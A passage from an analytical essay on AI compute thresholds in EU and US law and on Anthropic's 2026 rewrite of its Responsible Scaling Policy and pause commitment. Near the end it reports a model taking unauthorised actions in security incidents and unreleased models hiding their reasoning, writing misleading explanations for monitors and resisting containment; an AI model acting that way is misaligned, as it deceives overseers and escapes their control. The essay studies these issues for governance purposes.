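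Taken at face value, Ho's best guess means that by late 2026 a developer could match the hypothetical 2023 model with a thousandth of the compute. His range runs from 8 × 10²⁰ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and even the higher figure is an eightfold fall in three years.

There are reasons to doubt the highest figures. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so researchers often have only a handful of models to draw a trend from. Some developers also prepare their models for the popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and Ho later described Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, lists three estimates with halving times of only six to eight months, including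 one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The older and newer figures also measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's estimate also covers later training and the compute a developer needs to match a capability that someone else has already reached. The compute needed to catch up matters more for a legal threshold, because regulators want to know how little compute a developer needs to build a dangerous model.

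### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most helped only a little. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

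Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the training run. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When they projected the trend to the much larger training runs of 2023, 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

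If this is right, a single halving time is misleading. A company with a huge budget gains much more from a new method than a university laboratory does, and part of what looked like steady invention came from spending more on a few old ideas. The historical rate also may not continue, because developers can't switch from LSTMs to transformers a second time. In his review, Ho calculated that these results imply only a 2.23-fold gain per year at 10²³ operations.

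But the evidence is limited. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and the projection extends five orders of magnitude beyond that. They also did not test better data or later training, which Ho thinks explain much of recent progress. Scale alone cannot explain why capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

The question matters most for the long-term future of compute rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if efficiency keeps improving, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, and that compute rules would fail altogether if a single consumer chip were enough. One A100 running for a year performs about 10²² operations. By the drift formula, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take only that many after nine years if compute needs halve every eight months, or after four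 years at Ho's tenfold annual rate. If the gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, it would take longer, because methods that help only in large training runs would be of little use to someone with one chip.

### Growing budgets and crowded thresholds

Rising efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, but growth in training compute creates strong pressure to raise it. Developers have mostly used these gains to build more capable models rather than cheaper ones. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold that only the largest models cross soon covers many ordinary ones.

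In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in Europe, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported crossing 10²⁵ operations. Researchers thought a few others had too, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that threshold worldwide, according to the Longterm Wiki. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross it in the coming months.

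Models passed the higher threshold later. Grok-3, the first model above 10²⁶ operations by Epoch's estimates, came out a month after President Trump revoked Biden's order, so the order's general threshold probably never applied to a publicly available model. It may still have had some effect, because companies had to report their plans as well as their finished models.

Cheaper chips add to the crowding. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so a given amount of compute costs about a third as much after three years. More companies can therefore afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, including some for which the legal duties are a heavy burden, but Heim and Koessler pointed out that cheaper compute does not make such a model any more dangerous.

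Whether a fixed threshold has become too high or too low therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to cover every model at least as capable as GPT-4 should lower it, because developers can now build such models with far less compute. A regulator who wants to examine only the most advanced models should raise it. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler took to mean a frontier group that changes over time. On that reading, the European threshold is now too low, even though DeepSeek-V3 fell below it.

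### Distillation, later training and use

Distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps to train a smaller "student", can also keep a capable model under a threshold. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Harned described how a company might exploit this in Europe by training a teacher above 10²⁵ operations, never offering it there, and selling only a student below the threshold. The plan might fail, since the Commission can judge a model by its abilities as well as its compute. A recital in the AI Act, a passage explaining the law's aims, also says that the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data. But this is hard to apply when a company trains its student on the output of another company's model and doesn't know how much compute was used to train that model.

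Training after the pretraining phase used to take little compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that it usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and advised regulators not to count it. They knew it could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would, but thought it was unlikely to let a model overtake others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Developers train these models, largely after pretraining, to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the early models' gains on some science and mathematics tests were about as large as a tenfold increase in training compute would have produced. Heim and Koessler had expected gains in this range, but a tenfold gain is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds. Developers also began to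 use more compute for reasoning training, which took up about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

Ranking models by training compute would put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. On the scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

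Erben and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened. They recommended counting all computation that directly changes the released model's weights, with specific exceptions, and admitted that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Their broader definition closes one gap but may encourage developers to find methods that fall just outside it.

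No definition of training compute covers inference, the stage when people use a finished model. A reasoning model can give better answers with more time, without any change to its weights. Users can also combine models. In an experiment Harned described, six freely available models improved on one another's answers and together beat GPT-4o on a test of following instructions. *Beyond Training (2026)* compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none imposes a duty based on compute used at inference. Such a duty would be hard to write, because a popular model uses enormous amounts of compute answering harmless questions.

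### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defence

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had raised many of these problems in 2024. As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The think tank CERRE (2025) made the related legal objection that the AI Act had begun with a technology-neutral definition of AI, and that a threshold based on a single technical number departed from that principle.

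Heim and Koessler agreed that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for danger, but they thought Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should be a first filter that selects models for closer testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. Biden's order mostly followed this pattern, since it required reports rather than particular safeguards. The AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce risks, but it also lets them argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous.

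They also argued that the alternatives work worse as a first filter. Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative, but they are expensive, nobody can run them before a model exists, and a company can choose the ones its model is likely to pass. The number of users is unknown before release. A measure of "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, would address the drift, but researchers do not agree on how to calculate it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)*, written by experts Newsom asked for advice after his veto, likewise treated thresholds as a compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure.

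The first-filter defence is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers only have to do some extra paperwork before the models pass the tests. It is much less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the tests. Erben and colleagues found that compute predicts average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task, and a model may need only one skill to be dangerous. Specialised biology models are an obvious worry, since they generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Biden's order had a separate threshold for them, but Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute was a sensible measure in biology.

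The Commission can close part of this gap by adding models below the threshold. A scientific panel can alert it to such a model, and the criteria for adding one include the quality of the training data and the number of users. SB 53 gives California's regulators no similar power over a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### A drift that lawmakers expected

Policymakers anticipated that compute would become a less reliable proxy. Biden's order and the AI Act both provided for updates, and the AI Act lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for one. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. All three provisions could succeed only if someone changed the number in time.

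That forecast was never properly tested in the United States, because Trump revoked the order after fifteen months, along with many of Biden's other orders. The revocation does not show that the number was wrong.

Europe is a better test. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states that September on its plans to revise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a change. Erben and colleagues then recommended 10²⁶ operations, with reviews twice a year and a focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

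LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk had a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, but the consolidated text that the European Commission published later that month kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

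Lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If the trends described above held, by July 2026 the largest training runs had grown about sixtyfold since then, and the compute needed for a given capability had fallen to about a fifteenth, even on the cautious eight-month estimate. A review every six months, as Erben and colleagues proposed, would have given the Commission five chances to respond.

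The delay is easier to understand because the amendment clause settles so little. It requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art", but better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure and growing budgets are a reason to raise it. Raising it to 10²⁶ would focus attention on the strongest models but remove the automatic duties from many models more capable than GPT-4. Lowering it would bring in far more models than the Commission could examine. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about one for each model Epoch AI had counted above 10²⁵ more than a year earlier.

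Heim and Koessler argued that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because society may become better at dealing with models of a given ability. If hospitals and banks repair their software, a model that could once have attacked them becomes less dangerous. Regulators therefore have to judge how dangerous a model is as well as calculate efficiency gains, and nobody has a reliable measure of how well society is adapting.

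European lawmakers correctly expected the threshold to go out of date. Their main error was overestimating how quickly the Commission would act. They could have relied less on the Commission by choosing a threshold that adjusts automatically. Heim and Koessler suggested, for example, setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest known model. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been about 4.6 × 10²⁵ in early 2025. Such a rule keeps up with growing compute budgets, but the threshold would rise even faster above the compute used to train models like DeepSeek-V3, and companies would have to disclose their largest training runs.

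### Rules for companies instead of models

A different solution is to regulate the companies that build the strongest models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for basing a company's duties on features of the company itself, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. A regulator would then examine how the company manages risk across all its work, and would not need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one or how to divide compute between a teacher model and its student.

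California has partly adopted this approach. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers of frontier models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is easy to check and does not depend on how efficiently a company trains its models. But the revenue test applies on top of the compute threshold, so it narrows the law further and still leaves out capable models trained with less compute. It also exempts a small company with a very capable model from those duties, a gap the California legislature acknowledged in the law.

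## Anthropic's pause commitment and its assumptions about tests and rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied the company's duties to what a model could do in tests, so Anthropic did not have to assume, as lawmakers who set compute thresholds do, that computing power would remain a good sign of danger. But the policy relied on forecasts that tests would show when a model had become dangerous, that rival companies would adopt similar rules, and that governments would help before Anthropic needed the hardest safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that some of these forecasts had failed and dropped its commitment to pause.

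### Thresholds, safeguards and the duty to pause

The policy covered only the most extreme risks, which Anthropic (2023) described as large-scale devastation that a model causes directly, either because terrorists or states misuse it or because it acts against its designers' intentions. The company dealt with bias and misinformation separately. It based the policy on work by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, an organisation that tests models.

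Under the policy's if-then commitments, if a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, then Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. If the safeguards were not ready, it had to pause.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Its models at the time fell under ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 had one part to prevent misuse and another to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic planned several layers of protection against misuse. It would vet users who needed special access, and separate programs called classifiers would check requests and answers in real time. Slower checks would look for patterns afterwards, and staff would block any newly discovered jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not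 yet know what models that capable would be like.

Anthropic also needed a warning before a model crossed a threshold, so it tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of other improvements. A model that passed was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. Since the next tests came after a fourfold increase, Anthropic would in theory always find out in time.

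That safety margin was the first part of the plan to fail. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict the margin. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required its staff to make the case that a model was still far from each threshold, so any serious doubt now counted against the company.

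### How the escape clause grew

Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's own example of the emergency exception in the 2023 policy. In it, "a clearly bad actor" is developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

Under the broader clause of October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. A rival no longer had to be threatening the world, as the 2023 wording required, but only had to be less careful than Anthropic with a similarly capable model.

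This condition was in a footnote. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic likewise said it was being more flexible while "maintaining our commitment".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's work on version 3, has said that escape clauses were part of the idea from the start and that a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. But Anthropic had drawn attention to the pause, which is one reason people disagree about whether the company later broke a promise.

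### Four forecasts and their results

When Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it listed the ways it had expected the policy to make AI safer. These amount to four forecasts.

| Forecast | Result by February 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would drive Anthropic to build better safeguards | Right for ASL-3, but Karnofsky saw little momentum towards ASL-4 |
| Other companies would adopt similar policies | Right about the policies, though not proof that rivals would pause |
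| Crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger | Mostly wrong, because the tests were ambiguous |
| Governments would help by the time Anthropic needed the hardest safeguards | Behind schedule, with laws on transparency but no coordinated safeguards |

The evidence for the first forecast is mainly Anthropic's own account. The company says it developed more accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard and found that it could afford to run them. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal made it easier to get their help. He is less certain that the effort was well spent. For example, the focus on preventing theft of the weights may have drawn attention away from ordinary security.

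OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have done so. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. Anthropic's commitment depended on whether rivals would accept comparable limits. Their policies were weak evidence that they would, because a company gives up far less by publishing a policy than by pausing.

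Version 3 also rested on a forecast, and this one was pessimistic about Anthropic's competitors where the earlier one had been hopeful. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company argued that if it paused while careless developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but said it was likely enough to prepare for.

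After two security incidents in July 2026, one of which involved unauthorised actions by the model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a temporary pause of this kind. Rivals will therefore sometimes stop for a few weeks, at least after a frightening incident, but these pauses don't show whether they would stop for a year.

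The forecast about governments may have been early rather than wrong. Anthropic complained in February that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. In June it said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could point to a White House accord that recommended giving outside evaluators access to AI companies. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was still asking for a law to control the pace of development.

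### The grey zone in biology

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little biological risk. Its models now pass most of the tests the company can run quickly. However, a model can answer questions about biology without being much help to a novice growing and handling real organisms, so good scores do not show that the risk is high.

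To find out more, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work. Karnofsky described it as a randomised controlled trial, meaning that participants are randomly selected to receive the help being studied. In February 2026, nine months after the safeguards took effect, Anthropic still called the evidence ambiguous.

A careful trial can still leave the question open. Suppose 50 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with a model's help and 50 attempt it without. Five succeed with the model (10%) and two without it (4%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +16 percentage points. The model may have been no help, or it may have raised the success rate fivefold. A bigger trial would narrow the range but take longer, and Anthropic found that more powerful models were already available by the time such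 studies ended.

Anthropic's original plan assumed that a model would cross one clear line. The company would then add safeguards, publish its evidence and use it to persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, Anthropic instead found a long "zone of ambiguity", in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't yet convince others that it is high. A company in that zone has to restrict itself while its rivals can reasonably say that nobody has demonstrated a danger.

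For ASL-3, the gap between the two kinds of evidence was tolerable because the safeguards were manageable and Anthropic could adopt them as a precaution. A pause would be much harder to sustain. Karnofsky thought it might take years to protect a model from state-backed attackers, and he expected the gap to last a long time. He feared that if Anthropic paused alone during that period, others would dismiss it as alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

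Anthropic could still follow the old rule despite the ambiguity. Since October 2024 it had been obliged to show that its models were far from the thresholds, so an inconclusive trial should have led to more safeguards, as it did in 2025. But the expectation that the same evidence would persuade rivals to do likewise proved wrong, so keeping the commitment was going to burden Anthropic alone, and more than it had planned.

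### Pressure on the assessors

Karnofsky objected mainly that the policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company's staff declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have to stop work for a long time, with little benefit to the public if its rivals carried on. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

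The problem was most visible with the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to identify the main dangers of a model with its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

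This is a weakness of any pledge whose maker also decides whether the trigger has occurred. Karnofsky's solution was to reduce the penalty for an unwelcome finding. The decision could also be given to outside assessors, who would have less to lose. Karnofsky favoured outside review but thought it was too untested to make a firm requirement at once, and that few suitable reviewers existed.

Karnofsky also concluded that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks had been such a goal, but the higher safety levels had not, because they were based on what would make the risk low rather than on what Anthropic could do. To meet them, staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make small improvements and hope that the deadline was far off. He compared this to a five-kilometre race, in which trying to beat your own record makes you faster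 than trying to beat the world record.

The comparison is limited because a runner who misses the world record comes to no harm, while a safeguard that falls short of what a dangerous model requires may fail completely. Anthropic can use achievable goals to measure how quickly it is improving, but not to determine whether it is safe to build the next model.

### What changed in version 3

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
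|---|---|---|
| Pause | Implied duty to stop if safeguards lagged | Duty to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of weights by states | Stronger security required at higher thresholds | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | Threshold at two years of past progress in one year |
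| Future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals |
| Reports | Published with particular models or safeguards | Risk Reports on overall danger every three to six months |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy and an anonymous channel for staff to report violations. If it justifies a decision partly by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

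Anthropic's remaining duty to delay applies to models that could transform AI research, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it must match their level of safety before continuing. Neither rule applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

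Version 3 also removed nuclear and radiological risks and all references to cyber operations, which the old policy had only listed as something to watch. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason and suggest that it may have considered these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic began internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it soon restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had good reasons to worry about hacking that would not cause a global catastrophe, but its catastrophic-risk policy had no rule for such hacking.

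Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world with the necessary skill.

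The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Version 3.0 referred to fitting two years of progress into one, but did not specify whether this meant the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the progress of AI. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

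Anthropic acknowledged that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company excluded the case in which AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace the same. To recognise that case, an assessor would have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. Under Version 3, an unwelcome finding would harm the company less, but the highest threshold is still hard to measure.

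The Roadmap has a good record so far, though the goals have varied in difficulty. By April Anthropic had completed two, launching some ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report. A harder goal was to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this for its biological weapons classifiers in October, almost three months early. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success, so the goal was a real test, but the company judged the result itself.

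### GovAI's mixed assessment

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3 and became more positive as they studied it. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something else in return. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

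They valued the Risk Reports especially for also covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally, since a model can be dangerous before any customer sees it. No other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also welcomed a new commitment to try seriously to match any rival's better safeguard if the cost was comparable.

They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public commitment would have caused a scandal, whereas reporting a high risk and defending the release anyway would probably attract less attention. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more transparent. Since Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, it would be "grading its own homework" until independent reviewers took over.

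Williams and Freund worried less about the lost commitment than some critics did, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also identified easy promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released its most capable models. They argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

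Their list of choices leaves out a limited pause. Anthropic could have promised to stop for a fixed number of weeks whenever its safeguards lagged, and then to justify any decision to resume. This promise would have been much weaker than the old one, but Anthropic would have known in advance how long each pause would last. Its conduct later in the year suggests it could have managed such a pause.

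### Commercial pressure as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation for the change is that the commitment was about to become expensive and Anthropic wanted to keep selling better models. The timing supports this, since Version 3 replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after the company admitted how hard it was to show that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it.

An earlier instance came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the set of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard no longer covered sophisticated employees or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic's technical reason was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model more easily through a jailbreak than through theft. That may be correct, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, which it activated later that month.

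Anthropic's example of an impossible safeguard also may not apply to the next standard in its old policy, ASL-4 security. The company quoted the research organisation RAND, which says that its highest level of security, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But according to Williams and Freund, ASL-4 security corresponded to the level below, SL4. RAND's remark about SL5 does not show that SL4 was impossible, though SL4 would still have been very hard to reach, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get there in time without slowing down drastically.

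Other facts fit the commercial explanation less well. Karnofsky began arguing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, although they cost money and sometimes block legitimate customers. Nobody seriously disputes that the tests were ambiguous or that governments had been slow.

Karnofsky's account also complicates the official one. He said that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026 and that he changed the policy mainly because of flaws in its design. On that view, the forecasts had failed some time earlier, and Anthropic acted once it understood the consequences. His account is detailed and includes admissions that embarrass the company, but he was defending his own work.

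The two explanations overlap, because a pause would lose Anthropic both customers and, in its view, influence over the safety of AI. It said openly that it did not want to fall behind. The failed forecasts explain why it would have had to bear these losses alone, while its decision not to accept them depended on how much it valued its market position. An outsider cannot tell from the policy how far it valued that position for commercial reasons. Anthropic came close to acknowledging the conflict in the policy, writing that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

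Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, wrote that staff with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would choose profits over safety. The report is evidence of distrust nine months after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, but it offers little evidence of why the company did so.

### The old commitment in late 2026

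The same report suggests what the old commitment might have required. More than two dozen people told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

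Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with the pause commitment. To apply it, Anthropic would have had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February it had struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it could hardly have ruled this out with confidence for much stronger models in November. It would also have had to explain how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. If the staff described their models accurately, the company probably could not have written a convincing explanation.

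In that case the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause even if it kept the models internal, because the commitment covered training as well as release. But Anthropic could probably have used the escape clause. OpenAI was reported to have similar models and similar trouble controlling them, so Anthropic could have argued that a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Instead of pausing, it would then have had to make a serious case for regulation to the US government.

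This conclusion depends on anonymous sources, and Mills did not say which company's models had failed which tests. A model can also be hard to contain without being capable of causing a catastrophe. The report is strong evidence that the old rule would have been at issue by November, but not proof that Anthropic would have violated it.

Six days later Amodei announced a delay anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to release. CyberScoop quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The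 company had also limited its own staff's use of one model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it could continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic was therefore doing much of what the old policy had called for, nine months after dropping the commitment. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic could evidently bear a short delay, and its shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7% after the announcement. Karnofsky had argued against the commitment with a pause of several years in mind, which would be far more expensive. Amodei still called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

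He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. This follows the pattern of version 3, in which the company recommends strict rules for the whole industry but adopts milder ones alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even its own practices are "still woefully inadequate".

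The delay in November differed from the old commitment mainly in the condition for resuming. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to put specified safeguards in place before resuming. In 2026 it only had to be satisfied with its progress, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it resumed because the safeguards were ready or because a competitor was getting ahead.

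## Whether a wrong forecast means the pledge was a wrong decision

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because rivals and governments had not responded as it had hoped. A failed forecast can be a good reason to change a pledge, but it does not show that making the pledge was a mistake. Critics of AI safety measures often draw that conclusion anyway, arguing that the harm did not come, so the caution was a mistake. The argument needs five premises:

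1. The harm did not come.
2. It would not have come without the caution either.
3. Its chance had therefore been small from the start.
4. The people who decided could have known this.
5. Caution against so small a chance was not worth its cost.

A critic who calls a pledge a wrong decision just because no harm occurred ignores the decision itself. It can also be hard to establish that no harm occurred. OpenAI, for instance, could look for misuse of GPT-2 only on public forums.

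### The dispute over GPT-2 in March 2025

OpenAI later came close to making this argument about GPT-2. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden step. A developer who expects this can only use today's systems to practise for that moment, and so treats them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example. It now expected gradual progress, in which a developer learns how to make the next system safe through iterative deployment, which means releasing the current system and watching how people use it.

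Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes what appears to be an earlier version of the passage, which called the caution "disproportionate". The other version adds that "safety lessons come from" such caution, which is slightly more favorable to the 2019 decision.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2 and has accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He asked what part of the caution over GPT-2 was "premised on thinking of AGI as discontinuous" and answered, "None of it." He considered the staged release to be iterative deployment already, since OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he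 added that many safety experts had appreciated this care given the information available at the time.

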